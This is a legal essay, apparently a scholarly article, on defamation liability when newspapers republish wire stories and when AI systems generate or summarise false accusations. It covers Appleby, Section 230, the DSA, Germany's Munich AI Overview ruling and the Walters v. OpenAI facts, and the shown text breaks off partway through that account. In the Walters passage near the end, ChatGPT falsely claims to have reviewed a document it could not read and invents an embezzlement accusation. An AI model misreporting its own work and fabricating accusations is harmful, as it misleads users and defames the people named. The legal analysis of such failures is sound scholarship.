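What makes a supplier reputable is an old question. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Everything Old Is New Again, Part MDCCCXI* describes *Binns v. M'Corkle*, an 1811 Pennsylvania case in which the judge considered what should happen when one newspaper copies a libel from another. He worried that an editor might plant a story in an obscure paper in a remote part of the country and then reprint it near the victim's home. He thought copying a crime report from a "distant and respectable paper" looked more innocent. He would have excused a republisher who acted without malice and named the source, so that the victim could sue the original libeler.

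The supplier need not be a traditional agency. *Newspaper escapes liability over wire service story* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 1996) summarizes *Howe v. Detroit Free Press*. The Free Press had printed a San Jose Mercury News article that it received through a wire service part-owned by the newspaper company Knight-Ridder. In the article, the baseball pitcher Steve Howe blamed his father's drinking for the family's money troubles. The father sued, and a Michigan appeals court ruled for the Free Press, finding that a reasonable person in the paper's position would not have checked the story independently and that newspapers customarily relied on such services.

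### Appleby v. Daily Hampshire Gazette

*Appleby v. Daily Hampshire Gazette* (1985), decided by the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts, most clearly shows the reasons for the defense and its limits. In June 1978 police searched Kenneth Appleby's property in West Springfield after two informants accused him of kidnapping and murder. They dug up his land but found no bodies. The investigation led to his convictions for assault and battery, rape and kidnapping. In 1981 and 1982 he brought about 94 suits against newspapers, broadcasters and individuals. He objected to various reports, including that he had tortured and murdered young men and admitted burying bodies on his property.

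The appeal concerned four newspapers, which had published about 48 articles on him over three years. Forty-four were word-for-word copies of stories from the AP or United Press International. The Boston Globe's staff wrote three of the others, and the Daily Hampshire Gazette's wrote one.

The court ruled for the newspapers without a trial, although juries normally decide whether someone has been negligent. The judges held that in ordinary circumstances no reasonable jury could find a newspaper negligent for relying on a reputable wire service. The papers had submitted undisputed statements that both agencies had excellent reputations for accuracy, and that the papers customarily printed agency stories without corroboration and seldom had the staff or money to do otherwise. The court took this custom into account but noted that a practice can be negligent even if the whole trade follows it.

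The court's main reasons were cost and free speech. Verification takes time and money, and a duty to verify would probably limit small papers to covering only local events. They would then struggle to compete with papers that could afford to check stories or fight lawsuits. The court also feared that publishers would censor themselves by dropping true stories they could not confirm.

Appleby conceded most of this for news from far away. But he argued that a newspaper is negligent whenever it could easily have checked a story and did not, and all four papers were fairly close to West Springfield. The court refused to treat easily checked stories differently. A local story can be very expensive to confirm, and a remote one may take only a long-distance call. A publisher could rarely be sure that a court would later agree about which stories were too hard to check, so this narrower duty would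 lead to the same self-censorship as a general one.

The defense has two exceptions: a newspaper may be negligent if a story is so improbable or inconsistent that the paper should have doubted it, or if the paper knew, or should have known, outside facts that cast doubt on it. The ease of checking may then become relevant. A serious accusation alone is not enough to make the paper negligent, because agencies routinely report murder investigations.

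The four staff articles raised a separate question because the reporters had used their own words. In judging negligence about the truth, the court saw no difference between reprinting an agency story and accurately restating it. It applied this reasoning even to a Globe article that repeated a report that Appleby had confessed while noting that the local police discounted it.

This is more generous than the advice of the Digital Media Law Project, which warns bloggers that they will probably lose the defense if they modify a story and comment on it. The difference may come partly from state law and partly from the kind of change, since commentary often adds a new accusation, while a rewrite that keeps a dispatch's meaning does not.

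*Appleby* has a fairly clear consequence for newspapers that use software to shorten agency stories. If the summary is accurate, the newspaper is in the same position as the Globe. If the software changes "police questioned the treasurer" to "police charged the treasurer", the newspaper cannot blame the agency. The defense excuses the newspaper from investigating the treasurer, but it must still compare its summary with the agency's story.

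### An agency story written partly with AI

Suppose a reporter at a reputable agency uses a model to translate a foreign court report, and the translation misidentifies a witness as a defendant. A local newspaper prints the agency's story unchanged, unaware of the mistake and with no reason to suspect one in an ordinary court story. The *Appleby* court based its decision on the agencies' reputation for accuracy and did not ask how individual reporters had worked. The newspaper would therefore have a strong defense, but the agency would not. The court expressly left open the claims against the agencies themselves.

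The newspaper's position would be weaker if it knew the agency sent out machine translations nobody had read. An agency's AI policy is therefore useful evidence of whether its customers' trust is reasonable.

The Associated Press (AP) has loosened its AI policy since 2023. Its guidance that year let staff experiment cautiously with ChatGPT but not use it to create publishable content, and told them to treat any AI output as "unvetted source material". The AP revised its rules in July 2026. According to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026), its journalists may now use AI for early research, transcription, translation and document summaries, and for help with headlines and story summaries. AI may not replace original reporting, source verification, fact-checking or editorial judgment, and a journalist must review all of its output.

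Customers had pressed for such limits. News Machines' *How the Associated Press Built its AI Strategy Without Breaking Trust* quotes AP product manager Aimee Rinehart as saying in March 2025 that many of the businesses AP serves do not want generative AI. The article also describes two early bans, one on generated images and one on sending customers anything a journalist has not reviewed.

A newspaper could cite these rules to explain why it trusted an AP story, but they guarantee less than they may seem to. An editor who doesn't know the original language can review a smooth English translation, but is unlikely to notice if it has turned a witness into a defendant. A newsroom rule is also weaker than a warranty in a contract, and it protects customers only if the staff follow it.

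### A syndicated feature with hidden AI use

The publishers of "Heat Index" would have had a harder case. Suppose, as before, that its hammock article had falsely accused Mark Ellison of stealing from the national park. The newspapers did not know that the writer had used a chatbot, so the concealment would help them. They printed the pages as they received them, and a reader who had never heard of Ellison would have found nothing odd in the article.

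It is unclear whether King Features counts as a reputable news agency. It had a long record and a respected owner, but a good reputation for supplying crosswords doesn't show that it reports carefully. The *Appleby* court did cite a 1966 decision in favor of The Washington Post in a case about a syndicated column, but that case was decided on malice, not negligence.

The reasons for the defense also apply less well to a summer guide. The Florida court in *Layne* was concerned with prompt publication, and readers lose something if a newspaper delays a report of an indictment by a week. "Heat Index" contained nothing urgent, and a newspaper could have checked a sample of its names and quotations without delaying any news. The Sun-Times' habit of not reviewing King Features inserts would be relevant evidence of custom, but a court could find that habit careless.

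A newspaper that bought a second supplement from the same syndicator a month later would already know about the invented books and experts in the first. Under *Appleby*, such outside facts can be a reason to doubt a supplier's work, and a jury could then consider how easily the newspaper could have checked it.

King Features itself could hardly use the defense. Its source was a single freelancer rather than a news agency, and it was selling the article to others as a finished product.

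### A reporter who treats a chatbot as the source

Suppose the person asking the chatbot about the roofer is a reporter, and she puts the invented fraud accusation in an article. She doesn't know it is false, and the chatbot's answer is fluent and plausible, but the defense's other two conditions are a problem.

The AP sells its stories so that newspapers can print them, whereas the company behind a chatbot does not offer its answers as finished news. OpenAI's terms of service warn that output may be inaccurate and require users to evaluate it, according to AEI, an American think tank. A reporter who relies on that output without checking it is therefore going against the supplier's own instructions.

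She has probably also altered the text, although that matters less if she restated it accurately. A more serious difference is that there may be no earlier report to restate. The *Layne* judges assumed that readers would recognize a dispatch as someone else's work, but readers of this article would see her byline.

The result is different if the chatbot links to an AP story that the reporter opens and restates accurately. She is then relying on the AP, and the chatbot has only helped her find the story. If she copies the chatbot's summary without opening the link, she is relying on the chatbot to have summarized the story correctly.

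In The Daily Record's *Courts test new frontier of defamation law as AI enters the mix*, the media lawyer Bernard Rhodes says it is unclear whether journalists can use the wire-service defense for tools that are known to make mistakes. Another lawyer, Michael Nepple, says, "It's up to the person who receives the information to verify it."

The newspaper that employs the reporter can't avoid liability by saying that it trusted her. In one of the Smith cases, File notes, a New York court held that when publishers give an employee the power to decide what to print, "his recklessness becomes theirs". A newspaper that buys an article from a freelancer can at least argue that it chose the writer carefully, though a single freelancer is very different from an agency with a national reputation.

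Losing the defense would be expensive even for a publisher that eventually won its case. In *Defamation by AI*, Fuller (2026) points out that disputes over negligence and actual malice often require costly discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. He thinks claims against people who republish fabricated AI content could rise sharply, even if courts keep rejecting claims against the AI companies.

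### A developer who says its model relied on reputable news

An AI company might try the defense too. It could argue that its model learned from reputable newspapers, or looked up their articles before answering, so the company is no more to blame for an error than the Tampa Tribune was.

The argument from training is weak because a model's answer is not an AP story, even if the model was trained on AP stories. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* explains that models generate successive words by probability and can easily produce false accusations, with no guarantee that the output will be faithful to the training data. If the model made up the accusation against the roofer, no newspaper published it, so the company had no story on which it could reasonably have relied.

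The argument is stronger when the chatbot relies on search. Suppose the AP wrongly reports that the state revoked the roofer's license, and a chatbot finds the story and summarizes it accurately. The supplier is reputable, and under *Appleby* the defense covers an accurate restatement as well as a reprint. It would be strange to excuse a newspaper that rewrote the story but hold the AI company liable for doing the same. The company would still have to show that the accusation was in the story, which should be possible if it keeps a record of the pages the model used.

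Even this version of the defense applies only while the company has no reason to doubt the story. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson argues that a company is liable if it keeps publishing a defamatory statement after learning of the error, whether it copied the statement from a wire service or generated it with code. Once the AP has corrected its story and the roofer has told the company, having relied on the AP no longer helps the company much.

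### Whether known errors defeat the defense

Rhodes's point about known mistakes is the main objection to extending the defense to AI. The defense requires that a publisher have no reason to doubt the text, and it is widely known that chatbots make things up. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) quotes Volokh's related argument that even if users think AI programs are no more reliable than gossip, gossip can be damaging and a victim can sue over it. He was writing about the liability of AI companies, but the comparison is worse for the person who repeats the answer, because someone who regards a source as gossip has little excuse for printing what it supplies.

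The reply is that all sources make mistakes. The *Layne* judges acknowledged that even the best agencies occasionally send out libelous copy, and they protected the Tribune anyway. In *Appleby*, the newspapers proved the AP's reliability with statements about its reputation, and nobody counted its errors. Researchers can measure a model's error rate much more directly by giving it thousands of questions with known answers. Models also improve, so a court's view of the chatbots of 2023 may not hold for later ones. If an AI tool made fewer mistakes than a respected agency, it would be hard to explain why a newspaper could trust only the agency.

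This reply is right that a supplier need not be perfect, but an average error rate may not answer the question a court would ask. A tool that writes short reports from football results might get 9,999 of 10,000 scores right. That record would support relying on it for scores, but it would be almost no evidence of whether a newspaper can trust the tool to report the criminal record of a man who shares his name with forty other people. Any measurement would have to cover the kind of statement the newspaper wants to print.

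Accuracy is also only part of what makes a news agency a reasonable source. The AP has its journalists check a story before sending it out, and it expects newspapers to print it. A chatbot's developer usually tells users to check the output themselves. This difference would remain even if the two had the same error rate, but it depends on what the companies offer and could change. If a company promised that it had checked every statement in the news text it sold, and had a good record of doing so, there would be a strong case for treating it as a news agency, even if software did most of the checking.

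The *Appleby* exceptions concern doubts about particular stories, so a newspaper might argue that a general warning is not a reason to doubt any particular sentence. But the exceptions apply only after a newspaper has shown that its supplier is reputable, and a newspaper that relies on an ordinary chatbot has trouble showing that.

The objection has less force when the victim is a public figure. An editor may know that chatbots often err and still have no serious doubts about a specific answer. The Daily Record suggests that actual malice may be hard to prove against someone who relied on AI unless there were clear warning signs. But if a private person like the roofer sues for negligence, the failure to check could be enough.

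### Whether cheaper checking changes the rule

*Appleby* depends heavily on the cost of verification. In 1985, a small newspaper that wanted to confirm a story had to assign someone to telephone the police or visit the courthouse. Software can now compare the names, titles and quotations in an article with public sources before an editor finishes reading it. If a check costs almost nothing, the claim that requiring one would drive small papers out of national news is much less convincing.

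Easy automatic checking also weakens the court's objection to sorting stories. The judges did not want publishers to have to guess which stories a court would later call easy to verify, and a newspaper that runs the same automatic check on every story does not have to guess.

But automated checking saves more work on some claims than on others. A program can look for a book in a library catalogue or a quotation in a published speech, but it cannot confirm what an anonymous official told an AP reporter. Much of the news that agencies sell is not yet in any public record. A program may also find the same false dispatch on fifty newspaper websites and count each copy as a separate confirmation.

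Some errors would survive a proper check. Before one agency sent out the Annie Oakley story, its reporter confirmed it with a police inspector in Chicago. In Oakley's suit against a newspaper in Elmira, New York, a state appeals court accepted that the paper had no duty to investigate the story itself if more care would not have prevented publication. The same reasoning would protect a newspaper today if a reasonable automatic check would have missed the error.

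False alarms also create work. If a program flags thirty sentences a day and twenty-nine are correct, somebody still has to investigate all thirty. Running the program also carries a legal risk for the newspaper, because a flag may count as a reason to doubt the story. An editor who ignores a flag could be in a worse legal position than one who never bought the software. Courts could reduce this problem by also treating the failure to run a cheap, widely used check as possible negligence, so that a newspaper gains nothing by avoiding it.

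There is still a good argument for leaving most of the checking to the agency. When a thousand newspapers receive the same story, one careful check by the agency takes less work than a thousand separate checks, and the agency can speak to its own reporter. The argument is strongest for breaking news from an agency that does check, and much weaker for a feature that a syndicator bought from a freelancer and resold without reading.

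Easier checking does not automatically change the rule in *Appleby*. Under that rule, the ease of checking matters only once a newspaper has some reason for doubt, and a Massachusetts trial judge would have to apply the rule as it stands. But the ruling covers "ordinary circumstances" and rests partly on the newspapers' undisputed evidence that they could not practically corroborate what they printed. If most newspapers began running automatic checks on agency copy, a newspaper that ran none could no longer offer the same evidence, and a claimant could cite industry custom as a reason to find that newspaper negligent.

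## Hosts, search engines and text they generate themselves

A newspaper that relies on the wire-service defense has chosen the stories it prints, but bookshops, web hosts and search engines pass on too much text for anyone to read in advance, and the law requires less checking from them. An AI company that wants the same treatment has to show that the text it displays came from someone else.

### What a bookshop must know

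Under section 581 of the Restatement, booksellers are not liable for libels in their stock that they have no reason to know about. The US Supreme Court gave a practical reason for such leniency in *Smith v. California* (1959), a case about obscenity. A Los Angeles ordinance punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know the contents. The Court struck it down because booksellers would tend to sell only the books they had inspected, and customers would lose access to many lawful books as well.

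Distributors still have to notice warnings. In the English case *Vizetelly v Mudie's Select Library* (1900), a publisher had advertised in periodicals for the return of a book that contained a libel. The library overlooked the notices and kept lending the book. One of its directors testified that it employed nobody to look for libels, and that risking an occasional lawsuit was cheaper. The library lost because it needed some way to find out when a publisher had withdrawn a book, though it did not have to read every book it lent.

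### From *Cubby* to Section 230

An American court applied this distinction to an online service in *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991). CompuServe sold access to online forums and had hired another company to run the one on journalism. That forum carried a third company's daily newsletter, which a competitor accused of defaming it. CompuServe did not review the newsletter before it appeared, and the judge compared the service to a library or newsstand. The competitor had no evidence that CompuServe knew or should have known about the statements, so CompuServe won without a trial.

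A New York judge ruled against a rival service in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995). An anonymous user of Prodigy's bulletin board had accused a brokerage firm of fraud. Prodigy marketed itself to families, set rules for posts and used software to screen out offensive words. The judge held that this control made Prodigy a publisher, which exposed it to liability for posts it had never read. Together, the two rulings gave online services a reason not to check users' posts at all.

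Congress removed that reason in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Its main provision bars courts from treating a "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as the "publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider". Most websites and apps count as interactive computer services. A separate provision protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith.

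Courts soon read the statute to do more than reverse *Stratton Oakmont*. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user had advertised T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran complained repeatedly to AOL, but more posts appeared. The federal appeals court in Richmond held that Section 230 rules out a distributor's liability too, because otherwise every complaint would push the service to investigate or delete. An American host therefore has no duty under defamation law to check a user's post, even after a complaint. If the homeowner falsely accuses the roofer of fraud on a neighborhood forum, the roofer has a claim only against the homeowner, even if he sends the forum's owner his valid license.

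Section 230 may protect the homeowner too, because it covers users as well as providers. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied it to a woman who had reposted someone else's article. If the chatbot's answer is information from the AI company, the homeowner could argue that she only passed on another's words. That argument is weaker under *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, asked whether the source had supplied the material for publication online. A chatbot's answer goes to one user in private.

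Section 230 covers only online material, so it would not have protected the newspapers from liability for their printed copies of "Heat Index". It can cover material that a website has bought. In *Blumenthal v. Drudge* (1998), AOL escaped liability for a gossip column it had paid to carry.

### The material-contribution test

Section 230 defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of information. The same text can therefore have several providers, and a service has no protection under the section for text it helped to develop.

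Almost anything a website does to a post might count as development, so courts have narrowed the term's meaning. The leading case is the Ninth Circuit's *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). A flat-sharing site required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and to choose their roommate preferences from menus. The court held that a website develops content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The site was not protected for the allegedly discriminatory answers it required, but it was protected for what users wrote in an open comment box.

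The judges gave an example that suits AI summaries well. An editor who corrects a user's spelling keeps the protection, but loses it by deleting "not" from "he did not steal the artwork", because the deletion creates the libel.

### The European rules for hosts

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 regulation, also protects those who handle other people's content, but the protection depends on what they know. Under Article 6, a host is not liable for what it stores for users if it has no actual knowledge that the content is illegal and acts promptly once it finds out. In a claim for damages, it must also have been unaware of facts that made the illegality apparent. Hosts must give people a way to report content, and a report counts as knowledge if a diligent host could recognize the illegality from it without a detailed legal examination. The roofer could include his license in such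 a report, so it would help him more in Europe than in America.

Article 8 bars authorities from giving these services a general duty to monitor what they carry or actively look for illegal activity. A member state could not, for example, order every forum to fact-check its users' posts. Courts may still order a service to end or prevent a particular violation. Article 7 addresses the *Stratton Oakmont* problem by ensuring that a host does not lose its protection just because it voluntarily searches for illegal content.

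The DSA's preamble excludes from the liability exemptions any information that comes from the service itself. Courts in both Europe and America must therefore first decide whose information an AI answer is.

### Whether generated text is another's content

The argument for protecting the company is that it supplies only a tool that rearranges existing material on request. A language model learns from other people's writing, a search summary draws on other people's web pages, and the user decides what to ask.

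American appeals courts have accepted something close to this for ordinary search. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man searched for his own name and found an extract that placed the phrase "indecency with a child" next to the title of his unrelated lawsuit. Both came from the same list of court decisions, and Google's software had joined them with an ellipsis. The Sixth Circuit held that Section 230 protected Google. In *Marshall's Locksmith v. Google* (2019), the D.C. Circuit held that it also protected search engines that had turned scam locksmiths' false addresses into pins on a map. The pins were new, but the false information in them came from the locksmiths.

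Grünecker makes a related point about Europe. Search engines have always ranked and organized information automatically, and modern ones also summarize it. It is not obvious why a company should become the author when the result is written in ordinary sentences.

The opposing argument is that a model produces new words and sometimes a new accusation. Every word in the O'Kroley extract came from the source, but nobody had written that the state revoked the roofer's license for fraud until a model generated that sentence, so a court could not attribute it to another provider. The homeowner's question contained no accusation. The model's training text supplied general knowledge of licenses and fraud, but that does not make the people who wrote it providers of the sentence, just as a reporter's teachers are not the providers of her articles.

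Remarks by the statute's two main sponsors and a Supreme Court justice also favor this side, though they don't bind courts. The sponsors, Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, told The Washington Post in 2023 that they did not think the statute covered generative AI. During the argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* that year, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI output can go beyond selecting or digesting content and so fall outside the protection.

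The *Roommates* test divides the cases much as the republication rule does. A company has a fair claim to protection when its search tool accurately summarizes a false accusation, because the tool adds nothing unlawful. If the tool itself adds the accusation, it contributes what makes the text defamatory. This approach gives the company a reason to summarize its sources accurately but no reason to check whether they are true, because under *Zeran* an accurate summary of a false page would stay protected even after the roofer complained.

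### *Bouck v. Meta* and the other American rulings

The most direct American ruling so far, *Bouck v. Meta*, concerns advertisements. The plaintiffs lost money in a pump-and-dump, a fraud in which promoters talk up a cheap share and then sell their own holdings. They had joined investment groups after seeing ads on Facebook and Instagram. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), a post on Tushnet's blog, describes one ad that appeared to show Kevin O'Leary, a businessman known from the television program *Shark Tank*, promoting a private group for stock tips.

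The scammers had allegedly used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that takes an advertiser's message and generates more text and images around it. In March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court for Northern California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He accepted that the tool would not have produced the language without the scammers' prompting, but wrote that the language was "still the creation of Meta". He also cited *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), in which another judge of the same court let a claim proceed because Meta's tools allegedly optimized the appearance of scam ads.

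On the same day, Seeborg dismissed a very similar case, *Suddeth v. Meta*. Those plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the fraudulent ads widely, but Section 230 applied because the scammers had written the ads themselves. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests reading *Bouck* to mean that the statute covers text copied verbatim from a user or an index but not new material from a model.

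A company's part in creating the text is easier to show for a fabricated accusation than in *Bouck*. The scammers asked for an ad promising large returns, whereas the homeowner asked a neutral question. If Meta helped to create the scammers' ads, it is hard to see how a chatbot's developer did not help to create an accusation that its user never suggested.

Meta reviewed ads before running them, and Seeborg also thought that even a cursory look would have aroused suspicion. Meta replied that software had done the review. Seeborg called this "confounding", since Meta had chosen to use the software and could not then plead ignorance. One objection, made on Eric Goldman's blog, is that Seeborg never properly considered when a machine can be said to know something. The objection is fair, but if review by software never counted as knowledge, a company could avoid knowing about any fraud by taking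 people out of the review.

But *Bouck* is weak authority. The judge assumed that the allegations were true and made no findings, as Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) stresses, and no other court has to follow him. In June he dismissed the case on a different ground, a federal law that bars certain state-law class actions over false statements that lead people to buy securities. The plaintiffs had overcome Meta's Section 230 defense by arguing that Meta helped make the false statements, and that argument brought their claims under the bar. Another judge dismissed two similar cases for the same reason in July.

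No appellate court appears to have decided yet whether Section 230 covers generated text. OpenAI did not rely on the statute in *Walters*. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses the unusual theory in *Starbuck v. Google*, but that theory is about proving actual malice. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google in 2025 over an AI search summary that falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued the company. Its complaint resembles the Munich case because it alleges that the cited pages did not support the accusation.

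Appellate courts may also be slow to give guidance. In August 2026, in a case about social media addiction, the Ninth Circuit held that a company cannot immediately appeal when a judge rejects its Section 230 defense. According to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*, the reason is that the statute can provide a defense to liability but not immunity from being sued. *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (Cope, 2026) criticizes the decision for making it harder to end such lawsuits early. An AI company whose Section 230 defense is rejected in California would normally have to finish the case in the trial court before appealing, and many defendants will settle.

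Appeals courts also disagree about an older technology, recommendation algorithms. The Ninth Circuit regards them as neutral tools, but in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) the Third Circuit treated a feed of recommended videos as TikTok's own expression. A court that follows *Anderson* could easily treat a generated paragraph the same way.

### The Munich case

The most detailed court decision on AI search summaries is LG München I (2026), from Germany. The claimants were a publishing house with 12 imprints and a subsidiary that publishes on technology and history. On January 20, 2026, a search for the publisher's name with the German word for "scam" produced an AI Overview, Google's name for its generated summaries. It accused the publisher of dubious business practices, listed features of the supposed scam, such as luring customers into subscriptions and frequently changing names, and advised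 readers what to do. A search six days later produced a similar text. Both summaries cited a law firm's article that warned about a different business.

The publishers' lawyers complained by letter and email on February 2. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. A similar overview still appeared on February 10. Two weeks later Google asked for more information. By the time of the judgment, its overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

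Google argued that it was a search engine that automatically displays other people's information. Under German case law, such a company has to act only when someone alerts it to an obvious violation. Google said the complaint did not reveal one, because Google could not know whether the publisher was connected with the other companies. It also produced customer reviews complaining of unfulfilled subscriptions and poor service.

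### Why the overviews were Google's own statements

If someone unlawfully interferes with another person's rights, a German court can order them to stop, even if they were not at fault. The law is stricter with people who make a statement than with those who only help circulate other people's statements. The stricter rules apply to a search engine if a reasonable user would think it had taken responsibility for the content.

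Google fell into that category partly because the overviews had their own wording, but mainly because they contained claims, such as the frequent changes of name, that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court observed that the law firm's article would hardly have appeared as the leading source for these claims in ordinary search results. It attributed the text to Google because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms.

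The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, had been more lenient toward Google in 2018, when it held that a search engine need not check pages before listing them. It reasoned that a search engine usually has no contact with the pages' authors, and that people could not make sense of the internet without search engines. The Munich judges thought neither reason applied to an AI Overview. Google can check a summary against its sources without contacting their authors, and ordinary links make the internet usable without a summary above them.

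A 2013 Federal Court ruling, closer to the Munich case, held that Google was in principle responsible for autocomplete suggestions but normally had to act only after learning of a possible violation. The Munich court distinguished that ruling too, because autocomplete helps a user phrase a question, while the overview supplied an answer. Google warned at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but the judges noted that it offered nothing to support this.

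The DSA's protection for hosts did not apply because the overviews were Google's own statements. Even if it had applied, the court could still have granted an injunction, since Article 6 lets courts order a service to stop a violation. The EU AI Act did not help either side, as it only lets people in the claimants' position complain to a regulator.

### Links and cautious readers

Google also argued that reasonable users see the links, understand that the summary comes from other websites, and know not to trust AI blindly. This argument matters for anyone who puts citations or a warning next to AI text.

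The court replied that the links could not show where the accusation came from, because it was on none of the linked pages. It added that someone who makes a false statement does not escape liability just because a diligent reader could have disproved it. German courts already apply this principle to newspaper headlines and online teasers that make sense on their own, since many people read no further. The overview also made sense on its own, and nothing in it suggested that it might be unreliable, so users had no particular reason to check it.

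The judges added that Google's position would undermine its own product, because a summary would save people very little work if they knew they had to open all the links before believing it. This argument is persuasive for search summaries, which people consult for quick answers, but less so for a research tool whose users expect to read the sources. The judges also found that the overview contained no sign of unreliability, so a company that gives a prominent and specific warning might be treated differently.

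### What Google had to check

Comparing an overview with its sources would not catch errors in the sources, and other parts of the judgment show that a match may not be enough. Some of the forbidden statements, such as the claim that the publisher demanded payment from customers who had already paid, may have had a basis in customer reviews. Because these statements could seriously damage the publisher's reputation, Google had to show that they were probably true. The judges held that anonymous reviews did not show this, and noted that Google had not claimed that it or its AI had tested the reviews. Google could not say that it was only passing on what customers wrote, since it had built its own statements from their complaints.

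The outcome is therefore stricter than a rule against hallucinations. A company that summarizes a handful of angry reviews as "this business ignores written inquiries" may have to defend that sentence as its own, even though each review is genuine. However, the court refused to ban a statement that the publisher worked with a particular debt collector, because the statement was not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof and the publisher had not shown it to be false.

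### Notice, and the gap without it

Although the court treated the overviews as Google's own statements, it did not decide whether Google must check them before they appear. In paragraph 45 of the judgment, it raised the possibility that a duty to review a statement arises only after someone points out that it may be unlawful. The court did not need to settle the question, because the publishers had complained twice and Google had still not compared the overview with its sources. Grünecker therefore does not read the judgment as imposing a general duty to monitor.

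If the duty begins only with a complaint, Google does not have to check an overview until its victim finds it and complains. Finding it can be difficult because the system writes a new text for each search, so the victim may never see the version that a customer saw. The judgment also does not settle whether Google would owe damages for the period before a complaint, since an injunction covers only future conduct.

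The court was firmer that the duty could not be limited to obvious violations. It reasoned in paragraph 46 that such a limit would leave a gap in protection, because if Google could ignore any complaint that took investigation to confirm, a victim with no claim against the linked websites would have no claim against anyone. Google's defense illustrated the problem, since it had argued that it could not tell whether the publisher was connected with the dubious company.

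PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* summarizes this as a finding that victims would have no legal remedy if courts treated overviews like search results. The court's paragraph is slightly narrower. A victim could still succeed under the rule for search results if the falsehood was glaring. The court's reasoning is also compatible with requiring a complaint first, since it objected to letting Google disregard complaints that had no obvious answer.

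### Google's reply and the appeal

Google announced in June 2026 that it would appeal the German ruling. It said the case was about "specific and narrow errors" rather than the way AI Overviews present web content in general (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*). The company also said that the overwhelming majority of overviews are accurate, and that all search features sometimes miss context or misinterpret a page.

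The publishers complained about a particular falsehood that Google kept showing after they had reported it, and a high accuracy rate does not address that complaint. The rate would be relevant to the question in paragraph 45, because checking every summary in advance makes less sense if very few are wrong. The injunction is preliminary, and the appeal appears not to have been decided by early December 2026.

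### Contrasting decisions

In the main contrasting ruling, LG Berlin II held that Google had only created the technical conditions for presenting other people's content, which did not amount to the use that a trademark claim requires. According to SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), the court also stressed that the summaries matched the search results and backed each statement with a link. The firm reads both rulings as depending on whether the output still looks like a search result or has become an independent statement.

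The courts seem to disagree about how much control Google has over the summaries. The Berlin court wrote that Google does not steer their content, while the Munich court held Google responsible partly because nobody else could influence the algorithms. Both descriptions are accurate in a sense, because Google designs the system but does not choose each sentence. The Berlin court did not have to consider a duty to check after a complaint, because the claimant expressly said that its case did not rest on Google's failure to act after learning of a violation.

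Two other German courts have reached results closer to Munich's. In 2024, a court in Kiel held a business-information website responsible for wrongly reporting that a company faced deletion from the commercial register, although software had assigned the notice to the wrong firm without human involvement. In LG Hamburg (2025), the chatbot Grok replied to a user on the social network X with a list of organizations that supposedly depended on state funding. One of them denied receiving any. The court held that the company operating Grok's account had adopted the statement by presenting it there, and that users would give the answer particular weight because Grok itself described its statements as based on facts. The order is very short, and the defendant had submitted nothing to show that the claim was true.

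In September 2025, a Frankfurt court refused a doctors' association an injunction over an AI Overview about a surgical procedure. The association had sued under competition law, and the judges did not consider the text false when read as a whole.

English and Australian courts reached different results in older cases about search extracts. In *Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica* (2009), the English High Court held that Google did not publish an extract that its software had produced without human input. In *Duffy v Google* (2015), a South Australian court held Google liable for defamatory extracts that it continued to show after a complaint. The extracts in both cases came from other people's websites. The lack of human input helped Google in England partly because an identifiable person had written the words, but no such person exists when an accusation first appears in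 an AI-generated summary.

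## What a model developer owes: warnings, notice and fault

Even if a court treats a false answer as the developer's own statement, an American claimant must still show that the developer was at fault. Courts usually judge a publisher's fault by what its editors knew or should have checked before publication. But nobody at an AI company reads an answer before the user does, so any carelessness must lie in how the company built the model, how it described the model to users, or how it responded to complaints.

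A developer might therefore owe duties to design its model to make fewer errors, to warn users about the errors that remain, and to act when it learns of a particular falsehood. Only the last duty would require anyone to check a specific statement against evidence. *Walters v. OpenAI* was about design and warnings, because the claimant never complained to OpenAI before suing. *Starbuck v. Google* depends largely on complaints.

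### The false summary in *Walters v. OpenAI*

On May 3, 2023, the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued Bob Ferguson, then the attorney general of Washington State, over his office's investigation of the group. Frederick Riehl, who edits AmmoLand.com and sat on the foundation's board, had a press release about the suit and a link to the complaint. He decided to have ChatGPT summarize the complaint. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) reconstructs what happened from the chat logs and Riehl's testimony.

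Riehl first pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. Then he opened a new conversation, pasted only the complaint's web address, and asked for a list of the accusations against the defendant. ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and could not read documents. He entered the address again with no other text. This time ChatGPT replied with an apology, a claim to have reviewed the document, and a description of a suit accusing the foundation's unnamed treasurer of embezzlement. When he asked once more whether ChatGPT could read the link, it answered yes and named the defendant as Mark Walters.

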